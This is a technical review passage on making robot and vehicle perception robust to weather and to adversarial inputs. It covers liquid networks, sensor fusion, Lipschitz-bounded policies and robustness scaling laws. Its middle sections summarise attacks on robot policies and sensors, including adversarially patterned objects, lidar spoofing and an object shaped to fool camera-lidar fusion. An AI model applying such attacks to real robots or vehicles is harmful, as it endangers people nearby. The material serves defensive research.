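The CfC's lead over the LSTM is too large to attribute to chance in either city setting (Fisher's exact test, p < 0.01 on the lawn and p < 0.001 on the patio). The paper says that both liquid networks, the CfC and the NCP, outperformed the others. But on the lawn the NCP did slightly worse than the LSTM and 32.5 points worse than the CfC, so being liquid can't fully explain the CfC's lead.

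The gap was even larger when flights started farther from the chair. From 20 m, twice the usual starting distance, the CfC reached the chair in nine of ten flights, the NCP in five and the LSTM in none. From 30 m, the CfC reached it in two flights and the NCP in one.

In the test closest to bad weather, the drone had to follow a moving target on a sports field in glaring sun and strong wind. The CfC locked on to the target more than twice as often as either the LSTM or the NCP. Once locked on, though, the liquid networks followed it only slightly longer than the LSTM.

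The training images came from summer, autumn and winter, so season was not a new condition. The study shows that a policy trained in several seasons can fly in new places, but not that one trained only in summer can fly in winter.

Altering recorded images was a weak test of how the networks would fly outdoors. The team changed the images' brightness, contrast, saturation and noise, then measured how far each network's commands would have carried the drone off course. The LSTM was among the steadiest networks after the liquid ones, but it failed in most of its patio flights.

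### Were the rivals large enough?

MIT's *Drones navigate unseen environments with liquid neural networks* says that the liquid networks "outperformed many state-of-the-art counterparts", which were other compact networks for processing sequences. Every design received 128 features from the same simple type of convolutional network, and none was pretrained on outside images.

Chahine and colleagues accept that large models generalise well, but considered them too demanding for the drone's onboard computer. Their experiment therefore compares ways to use limited computing power, and they don't claim that small networks beat large ones in general. They cite a theoretical result that a network needs at least n × d parameters to be robust in the worst case, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of values in each. For their colour images of 144 by 256 pixels, d is about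 110,000, so 10,000 images would need about 1.1 billion parameters.

Hasani's thesis similarly compares a circuit of 28 connections, taken directly from the worm, with an LSTM and a plain network that had the same number of neurons. In a simulated running task, the worm's circuit succeeded in 73% of training runs, the LSTM in 10% and the plain network in none. On two easier tasks, the plain network succeeded in every run and the worm's circuit in 90% and 80%. The worm's wiring can help a tiny network on a hard task, but a larger plain network might catch up.

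Random seeds may also have affected the ranking, because Chahine and colleagues flew only one trained network of each design, the one with the lowest error on recorded data.

A study outside robotics shows how easily an effect of size can be mistaken for an effect of structure. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, tested networks on data that changed gradually over years, including a century of school portraits. A large convolutional network lost 13.7 points of accuracy on later portraits, while a small plain network lost 7.1. The convolutional network's built-in structure could explain its larger loss, but so could its size, since within three of the network families the smallest version also lost less than the larger ones. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that their comparison can't fully separate the two explanations. The driving experiment has the same problem, because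 its LSTM had 64 cells and its liquid controller had 19.

Farsang and Grosu reduce this problem by giving every network 19 neurons. They trained nine designs to keep a simulated car in its lane, then tested them in summer and winter scenes, averaging the results over three training runs. Attention shifted least under added noise in the most elaborate liquid networks. A simpler liquid version did about as well as conventional gated networks, so a changing time constant alone wasn't enough to improve on them. They measured attention and how closely the neurons' activity followed the road, but not how often the car left its lane.

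In a follow-up to the drone results, Quach, Chahine and colleagues from the same MIT group trained policies in one photorealistic simulation of an indoor scene, and the policies then flew a real drone between several targets outdoors (*Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*). This supports the claim that liquid policies can transfer, but it comes from the researchers who developed the approach. Zong, Bierly and colleagues (2025) review the wider literature in *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* and see considerable potential under changed conditions, but they stress that liquid networks need to become easier to scale.

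To settle this, someone could pair both a small image network and a large pretrained one with an LSTM and with a CfC, then train each of the four combinations several times without winter images. If the CfC still did better than the LSTM in winter when paired with the pretrained network, its liquid structure would be adding something that pretraining doesn't. If its lead disappeared, better image features would be enough. The evidence so far supports the CfC as a good choice for a small onboard computer, but doesn't show that it can substitute for scale.

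### Sensors with different weaknesses

The drones had only one camera. Adding radar gives a robot information that fog barely affects, and no change to the network that processes the camera images can supply that information. The system then has to weight the data from each sensor according to its reliability.

If two sensors have independent errors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the most accurate weighted average of their readings x₁ and x₂ is

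x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

Suppose the car ahead is 42 m away. On a clear day, the camera's distance estimate is typically off by 1 m and the radar's by 2 m, so the camera gets 80% of the weight. In fog, the camera's typical error rises to 8 m, and the camera reads 60 m while the radar reads 42 m. If the system updates the weights for the camera's larger error, the radar gets 94% of the weight and the combined estimate is 43 m. If it still uses its clear-day weights, the estimate is 56 m, which could make it brake too late.

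The benefit therefore depends on detecting when the camera has become unreliable. In 2020, Mario Bijelic and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*. They recorded 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe with cameras, lidar, radar and an infrared camera that uses its own timed flashes. Their network controls how much each sensor contributes by measuring the entropy of each small region of that sensor's data. Entropy is low when nearly all the values are alike, as in thick fog. They trained the network only on clear-weather data and found that it detected objects in real fog and snow better than earlier ways of combining the sensors.

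Entropy is only a rough guide to a sensor's reliability. An image of a clean white wall has low entropy even when the camera is working perfectly, while snowflakes can raise the entropy of a lidar scan and make the scan less useful. A network can learn better signs of failure, but only if its training includes examples of failures or an engineer supplies a model of how the sensor fails.

Robo3D, a 2023 benchmark, tests lidar systems on eight simulated problems, each at three strengths. The problems include fog, snow, wet ground, missing beams and interference between sensors. Because the benchmark covers only lidar, it can't show whether another kind of sensor would have compensated.

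In 2025, Dong-Hee Paek and Seung-Hyun Kong described a system that converts camera, lidar and radar data into a common form, then learns how much to use each sensor at each location. It can keep working when a sensor is missing. They report better detection than earlier methods on K-Radar, a collection of drives that includes fog, rain and snow. The system combines built-in structure with learning, since engineers choose the sensors and the common form.

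### Pretraining, simulated weather and large fleets

Pretraining on web photographs may explain why new lighting did little harm in LIBERO-Plus, and it could help with rain or snow in the same way. More direct evidence comes from the 2024 BRAVO challenge, in which networks trained on ordinary street scenes had to label unfamiliar ones, including real fog, rain, snow and night. The winning entry, from a team at Eindhoven University of Technology, beat more elaborate designs. It added a simple output stage to DINOv2, the pretrained image network mentioned earlier, and fine-tuned the whole system.

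This is good evidence for pretraining on images, but little evidence about other sensors, because the web has no comparable supply of lidar scans in fog. The challenge also scored how well networks labelled images, not how well they drove. A network that labels a snowy road correctly may still pass those labels to a driving policy that has never braked on snow.

Simulated weather can supply some of the missing lidar training data. Because the physics of fog is known, engineers can take a clear recording, weaken each echo according to its distance and add false echoes from droplets, while keeping the original labels. In 2021, Martin Hahner and colleagues trained detectors on lidar scans altered this way and improved their results in real fog from Bijelic's recordings. The same fog equation can correct an image or generate thousands of training examples. Generating examples avoids estimating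 t on the road, but it works only for effects that the simulation includes, and a fog simulation leaves out others, such as ice on the sensor's cover.

Driving companies have the most real-world data, but their published figures rarely isolate weather. Waymo's 2025 study of 56.7 million miles without a human driver found fewer injury crashes than a benchmark for human drivers. The cars drove in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, where snow is rare, so the result is almost no evidence about winter driving. The cars also combine cameras, lidar and radar, so we can't tell from their record what scale would achieve without that built-in structure.

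In another 2025 report, Waymo researchers found that errors in predicting how road users will move fall as a power law when training computation grows. That supports relying on scale for prediction, but the study didn't measure how well the cars detect those road users in fog.

Tesla relies on cameras and a very large fleet. In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into its driving software after four crashes in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. They show why total mileage is weak evidence of how the software performs in poor visibility, though they don't give a failure rate or show that radar would have prevented them. To test whether scale helps, a company would have to publish failures per mile in fog, snow and glare for models trained on different amounts of data.

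### When all the sensors get worse together

Weather can affect every sensor at once. A wet snowstorm can cover the camera lenses, the lidar window and the radar's housing within minutes. Giving more weight to the more reliable sensors then offers little protection, because all the readings may be degraded.

The weights can stay the same even when both sensors get much worse. If the typical errors in the clear-day example both grow tenfold, to 10 m and 20 m, the camera still gets 80% of the weight and the radar 20%. The combined estimate looks much as it did before, but its typical error has risen from 0.9 m to 9 m. The system must pass the uncertainty to the planner along with the estimate, because the estimate alone gives no reason to slow down.

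Shared causes also make the errors less independent than the formula assumes. If two sensors have the same typical error σ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ√((1 + ρ)/2).

If each sensor's error has a standard deviation of 2 m, averaging two independent sensors reduces it to 1.4 m. If slush covers both sensors and raises the correlation between their errors to 0.9, the figure is 1.95 m, so the second sensor adds almost nothing. An engineer can estimate this correlation by comparing both sensors with a surveyed target in bad weather, since a test in sunshine would miss the errors that slush causes in both.

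Once too little of the signal gets through, neither a larger model nor a better structure can restore it. The robot then has to clear its sensors or change its behaviour. Suppose a car can detect obstacles only 30 m ahead, needs half a second to react and can brake at 3 m/s² on snow. Its speed v must satisfy

0.5v + v²/6 ≤ 30,

which limits it to 12 m/s, or about 43 km/h. If the detection range halves to 15 m, the limit falls to about 29 km/h. The calculation needs an honest estimate of both range and grip, and snow reduces the two together.

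## Handling adversarial sensor inputs

Fog and snow degrade a robot's sensor input regardless of what the robot is doing, but an attacker picks the change to that input that does the most harm. A robot that copes with thousands of random disturbances may therefore still fail on a single one that an attacker chose.

An attacker's changes to an image can alter a robot's steering far more than random noise of the same size. Suppose a steering command is the sum of 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by +1 or −1. If every pixel changes by 0.001 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel and the command typically moves by 0.001 × √10,000, or 0.1. An attacker who chooses the direction of each change can make them all add up, which moves the command by 10.

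Barbara, Wang and Manchester measured a similar gap in the video game Pong in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024). An ordinary convolutional network started to lose when random noise reached a size of 18.7, but a change of 0.38 chosen by an attacker was enough to beat it. Assuming both figures measure the largest change to any pixel, the attack was about a fiftieth the size of the random noise. A test with random noise of size 1 would have missed this weakness.

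### Attacks on robots and vehicles

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, placed a ball with a 3 cm radius in a robot's workspace. They had used a computer to optimise its surface pattern to disrupt two VLAs, π0 and RDT. In simulation, the ball lowered average success across 13 tasks by 31.2 to 39.9 percentage points, depending on the model and how cluttered the scene was. On a real two-armed robot, success across five tasks fell from 60.2% to 28.4% for π0 and from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT. RDT was vulnerable despite its scale of 1.2 billion parameters and over a million robot recordings in training.

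The paper emphasises that success dropped to about 2% in cluttered scenes, where it was only about a third without the patterned ball. The team didn't test a plain ball, so some of the drop may come simply from having an unfamiliar object on the table. This effect is probably small, because balls with less thoroughly optimised patterns lowered success by only 8 to 19 points, and a plain ball should do no more harm than the weakest of these.

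The ball hurt performance more when only the wrist cameras could see it (16 to 21 points) than when only the overhead camera could (12 to 15). A wrist camera protects well against a knocked tripod, but a policy that relies on it is vulnerable to anything placed near the gripper.

Other attackers need less access to the model or want more control over the robot. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, disrupted several VLAs in the LIBERO simulator knowing only the parts that encode the images and the instruction. Developers often start from public models, so an attacker may be able to obtain those parts. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) considers an attacker who wants the robot to perform a particular wrong action rather than just fail.

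Lidar is vulnerable because it can't easily distinguish its own returning pulse from one that somebody else sent. In 2024, Takami Sato and colleagues tested nine commercial lidars and found that several newer ones vary the timing of their pulses, which makes it much harder for attackers to insert fake objects. Attackers could still hide real objects from some of them.

### Limiting how far an input can move the output

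Engineers can build a network whose output never changes much when its input changes a little. The measure is the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change:

|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ L |x₁ − x₂|.

If a network has a Lipschitz constant of 2, an input change of 0.03 moves its output by at most 0.06. This holds for every input, regardless of who chose the change or what data the network was trained on. The same reasoning applies to decisions. If a robot scores the left gripper 0.3 higher than the right, and the difference between the scores has a Lipschitz constant of 2, no input change smaller than 0.15 can reverse the choice.

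The simplest way to get such a limit for a deep network is to multiply the limits of its layers. If each of ten layers can magnify a change by up to 1.5, the overall limit is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. That would allow the same input change of 0.03 to move the output by 1.7, which is most of the range if commands run from −1 to 1. To keep the overall factor at 2, each layer could magnify by no more than about 1.07.

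The product of the layers' constants is often far larger than the constant of the whole network. Suppose one layer multiplies a camera signal by 1.5 and a joint signal by 0.5, and the next layer multiplies the camera signal by 0.5 and the joint signal by 1.5. Multiplying the largest factors gives 2.25, although both signals leave at 0.75 of their original size. Calculating the exact constant of a large network is impractical, and much of the research in this area is therefore about proving tighter limits.

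Even a tight limit offers little protection against the ball. Suppose the ball covers 1% of a 256 × 256 greyscale image, or 655 pixels, and changes each by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The total size of the change is 0.5 × √655, or 12.8, so a Lipschitz constant of 2 allows the output to move by up to 25.6. Lipschitz limits suit small errors spread over an image, or a slightly falsified joint or speed reading, but not visible objects.

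### What smoothness costs

Barbara and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated control problems. In the first, a motor had to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. The best policy switches the motor's direction abruptly at certain angles, which a smooth network can't do. Even so, limiting the network to a constant of 4 lowered the average reward only slightly, from −153 to −157. With a delay of a tenth of a second, or a small, deliberately chosen error in the sensor readings, only the limited network could still hold the pendulum up. Lowering the limit to 3 made the policy worse even without an attack.

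The table shows their results for Pong, averaged over four training runs. A perfect score is 21. The last three columns give the smallest disturbance that made the network lose, so higher is better.

| Network | Limit on L | Normal score | Random noise | Chosen, total size | Chosen, per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalization | 10 | −19.4 | – | – | – |
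| Spectral normalization | 100 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
| Cayley layers | 10 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 | 1.59 |
| Sandwich layers | 5 | 17.5 | 33.4 | 183 | 2.01 |
| Sandwich layers | 10 | 19.5 | 35.0 | Over 200 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich layers | 100 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 | 0.63 |

How the designer imposes the structure evidently matters as much as the limit on magnification itself. Spectral normalization scales each layer so that it magnifies nothing, then multiplies by the allowed factor. With a limit of 10, the largest magnification the team could find in these networks was 2.78, so the method restricted the policy far more than the limit required, and the policy never learned to win. The proof for sandwich layers covers each layer and its nonlinear step together, which lets the weights within a layer magnify some signals. At the same limit, networks with sandwich layers lost 0.6 points of normal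 score and withstood adversarial changes more than five times as large.

These results come from games and simulations, and the guarantee covers one decision at a time. A robot's slightly wrong action changes its next observation, so small errors can still build up unless the whole loop is stable, as in the argument for adaptive flight. Some designs aim for that stability. *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (2021) introduces networks with memory that let designers limit the total change in output over a whole sequence of inputs. *Bridging the Model-Reality Gap with Lipschitz Network Adaptation* (2021) uses a network with an exact, preset Lipschitz constant to make a robot behave like a chosen reference model. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses similar layers to learn an energy-like quantity that the controller must always be able to reduce.

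LipsNet, which Xujie Song and colleagues at Tsinghua University introduced in 2023, learns how smooth a policy should be in each situation, so the policy can still react sharply where the task requires it. The drawback is that no single smoothness limit, fixed in advance, covers every input. LipsNet++, the 2025 successor, adds a filter for noisy observations. Both are meant mainly to stop motors from jittering, which is a milder problem than an attack.

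### Checking one sensor against another

A robot can also compare readings that ought to agree. In the foggy road example, the camera measured the distance to the car ahead as 60 m and the radar measured it as 42 m. On a clear day, with typical errors of 1 m and 2 m, the two readings should differ by about √(1² + 2²), or 2.2 m. A difference of 18 m is eight times that, so averaging the readings would be a mistake. The disagreement shows that something is wrong, but the robot needs a third sensor or some knowledge of physics to decide which reading to distrust. If the camera's reading jumped from 42 m to 60 m in a tenth of a second, the car ahead would have to be pulling away at 180 m/s, which is too fast for a car, so the robot should distrust the camera.

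The designer has to choose how large a disagreement should trigger the alarm. Suppose the threshold is three times the typical difference, or 6.7 m. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a system that checks ten times a second will raise a false alarm about every 37 seconds. Requiring three consecutive readings above the threshold lengthens that interval to about two months of continuous driving, but it delays detection by another 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 25 m/s travels 5 m.

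A patient attacker can stay below the threshold. Shifting the camera's estimate by 3 m would rarely set off this alarm, but it would move the combined estimate by 2.4 m because the camera carries 80% of the weight. The check therefore limits the harm but doesn't prevent it, and more accurate sensors allow a lower limit.

Cross-checking sensors assumes that the attacker can't manipulate all of them. If an attacker makes the camera and the radar both report 60 m, the check passes. In 2021, Yulong Cao, Ningfei Wang and colleagues showed that one attack can fool two kinds of sensor. They designed the shape of a solid object so that a driving system using both a camera and lidar would overlook it. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, and in simulation the car hit the object in every run. Checking the readings against the laws of motion helps little here, because a real stationary object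 doesn't violate them.

Extra sensors of the same kind may not help. Yang and colleagues found that success fell by 14 to 19 percentage points when one camera could see a ball with an adversarial pattern, 25 to 31 points when two could, and 31 to 40 when three could. The model processes all the views together and has no separate check, so each additional camera gave the attacker another input to manipulate.

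### Why a smooth network may have to be large

The best theoretical argument for scale concerns the Lipschitz constant directly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many more parameters than fitting it at all. Let n be the number of training examples, d the dimension of each input and p the number of parameters. Any network that fits the examples more closely than the noise in their labels should allow must, with high probability, satisfy

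L ≥ about (ε/σ) √(nd/p),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, ε measures how far the training error falls below it, and "about" hides constants and logarithms. Merely fitting n examples takes roughly n parameters. Keeping L constant while doing so takes roughly nd.

In robot demonstrations, label noise is anything the observation doesn't determine, such as a tremor in the operator's hand or the operator's preferred speed. A policy that reproduces every recorded movement exactly has memorised some of this noise.

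The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are random, either +1 or −1. In many dimensions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L has nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so the chance that it matches all n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p adjustable parameters acts like a collection of roughly eᵖ functions. For one of them to fit the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which means L must be at least about √(nd/p), the bound given above.

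If 10,000 training images have 50 meaningful dimensions each, nd is 500,000, and a network with 20,000 parameters has a minimum Lipschitz constant five times that of a network with 500,000 parameters. The theorem's requirement is also close to the best possible. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function with n(d + 1) parameters that stores every example and places a smooth bump around it.

The result depends on several assumptions:

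- The inputs have to satisfy isoperimetry, which means that every smooth function of them stays close to its average. Bell-shaped distributions in many dimensions do. A mixture of such distributions may not, but the theorem covers mixtures as well. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a version without this condition, but for bounded inputs that law is only √(n/p), so smoothness no longer costs d times as many parameters.
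- The weights can't be enormous. With unlimited weights, some three-layer networks escape the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) shows that two-layer networks with the usual kinds of nonlinearity don't, up to a logarithmic factor.
- The examples have to be independent, which successive frames from a robot are not. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proves the same rate when each input depends on the one before, given enough data. His proof still needs the label noise to be independent from frame to frame, and an operator who reaches too far in one frame will usually do so in the next.
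- The network has to fit below the noise level. If training stops before that, the law doesn't apply.

Size is also necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Peter cites work showing that one kind of network, with random, untrained features, stays fragile however many parameters it has.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Networks trained to resist attacks became accurate at between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. Assuming an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts 1 to 10 million, which is closer to the observed range than the tens of thousands that ordinary fitting would need. They call this comparison highly speculative. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, they estimate that a robust network needs 10 to 100 billion parameters and suggest that nobody had yet built one large enough.

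That second estimate assumes an effective dimension in the thousands. The paper also mentions a published estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which makes nd about 560 million, well within the range of network sizes that existed in 2021. Until the right dimension is known, an engineer can't use the law to choose a network size.

### How adversarial training scales

Adversarial training searches for the most harmful small change to each training image and trains the network on the result. A network trained this way is known to resist only the attacks somebody has tried, whereas a Lipschitz limit bounds the effect of every change of a given size. But adversarial training doesn't restrict the architecture, so it is the natural way to test what scale can do.

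Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted scaling laws for it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker could change every pixel by up to 8/255, or about 3%. Ordinary accuracy on this set is close to 100%, but the best earlier network managed only 71% under attack. The team trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million images, nearly all of them synthetic, and fitted

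loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and E is the loss that remains no matter how large N and D become. The fit showed that the previous record-holder was too large for its dataset. A network with less than a third as many parameters beat it by about a point with the same training computation. Their best network reached 73.71%.

However, the fit also predicts that accuracy levels off near 90%. People score about the same, and matching them would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs, or hundreds of millions of times the computation used for the team's best network. The team concludes that real progress needs better algorithms and architectures, so their study of scale supports the case for structure on this problem.

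Invalid test images appear to cause part of the plateau. A small panel of three team members reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network, and GPT-4 classified them too. They judged 727 to be invalid because the attack had made the picture ambiguous or turned it into a convincing picture of another class. Without those images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. The remaining gap suggests that people do outperform the networks.

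Results from larger datasets are more encouraging. Also in 2024, Zeyu Wang and colleagues trained a network with about a billion parameters on roughly a billion web images and raised the record accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs by 11.4 points, which fits Bubeck and Sellke's suggestion that earlier networks were too small. Results for language models are more mixed. Nikolaus Howe and colleagues reported in 2025 that larger models were somewhat harder to attack, though not reliably, and that attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did from adversarial training.

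There is no such curve for robots yet. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA's image encoder to produce similar features with and without a harmful patch in view, and report that this made the model more resistant to both their own attack and earlier ones. They used only one model size. Repeating the experiment with several model sizes and different amounts of patched data would show whether the benefit grows or levels off.

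### Whether structure lets a small network be smooth

The theorem seems at first to put small structured models at a disadvantage. Bubeck and Sellke count a shared weight as one parameter, so tying weights together lowers p. The mug-grasp layer in the section on symmetry had four free weights, while an ordinary layer has 16. If both fitted the same noisy data equally closely, the symmetric layer's minimum Lipschitz constant would be twice as high.

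But the symmetric network may be unable to fit the noise. Suppose an operator reaches 1 cm too far in one demonstration and 1 cm too short in its mirror image. A mirror-equivariant policy must reach the same distance in both, so its best fit is the correct distance. Its training error therefore stays near the noise level, where the theorem doesn't apply. The symmetry restriction prevents the policy from memorising the noise, although it also causes unavoidable errors if the task doesn't have that symmetry.

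Structure might also help by lowering d, but symmetry alone doesn't lower it much. Ignoring an object's position and orientation removes six dimensions, so an input with 50 would drop to 44 and the requirement would fall by 12%. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about learning in general, noting that images keep tens or hundreds of dimensions in practice and calling the saving from symmetry "generally insufficient".

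The choice of d greatly changes how the theorem applies to the small drone networks in the previous section. The figure of 1.1 billion parameters given there was calculated with d as the number of values in an image. With an effective dimension of 50, the figure falls to 500,000. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a small robust network. It also doesn't show that the liquid networks are robust to an attacker, and nobody tested whether they are.

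Some direct evidence exists on whether built-in symmetry helps against attacks, but only for image classification. In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) built rotation and scale symmetry into convolutional networks without adversarial training. A fully symmetric version kept 64.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, but the attack was only about a third as strong as the one Bartoldson and colleagues used, so the scores aren't comparable. When the images were also blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted, the ordinary network scored 7.3% under attack. A network with an added rotation branch scored 13.6%, but one with both rotation and scale branches scored only 3.0%.

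The equivariance rule alone gives no reason to expect protection against adversarial inputs. It makes the network equally sensitive at every angle without making it less sensitive, so a change to the input that spoils one grasp will, when rotated, spoil the rotated grasp too. Any gain in robustness must come from something else, such as smoother features or less memorised noise.

A more drastic way to lower d is to give the policy fewer inputs. An arm that receives a mug's position and orientation and its own seven joint angles has 13 inputs, so by the nd rule 10,000 examples would call for 130,000 parameters instead of 500,000. A policy that small is also much easier to bound with Sandwich layers. A separate estimator still has to work out the mug's position from the full camera image, including anything an attacker has put in it. But splitting the system produces an estimate in physical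 units, which the robot can check against a depth sensor, the previous frame, or the place where its gripper last touched the mug.
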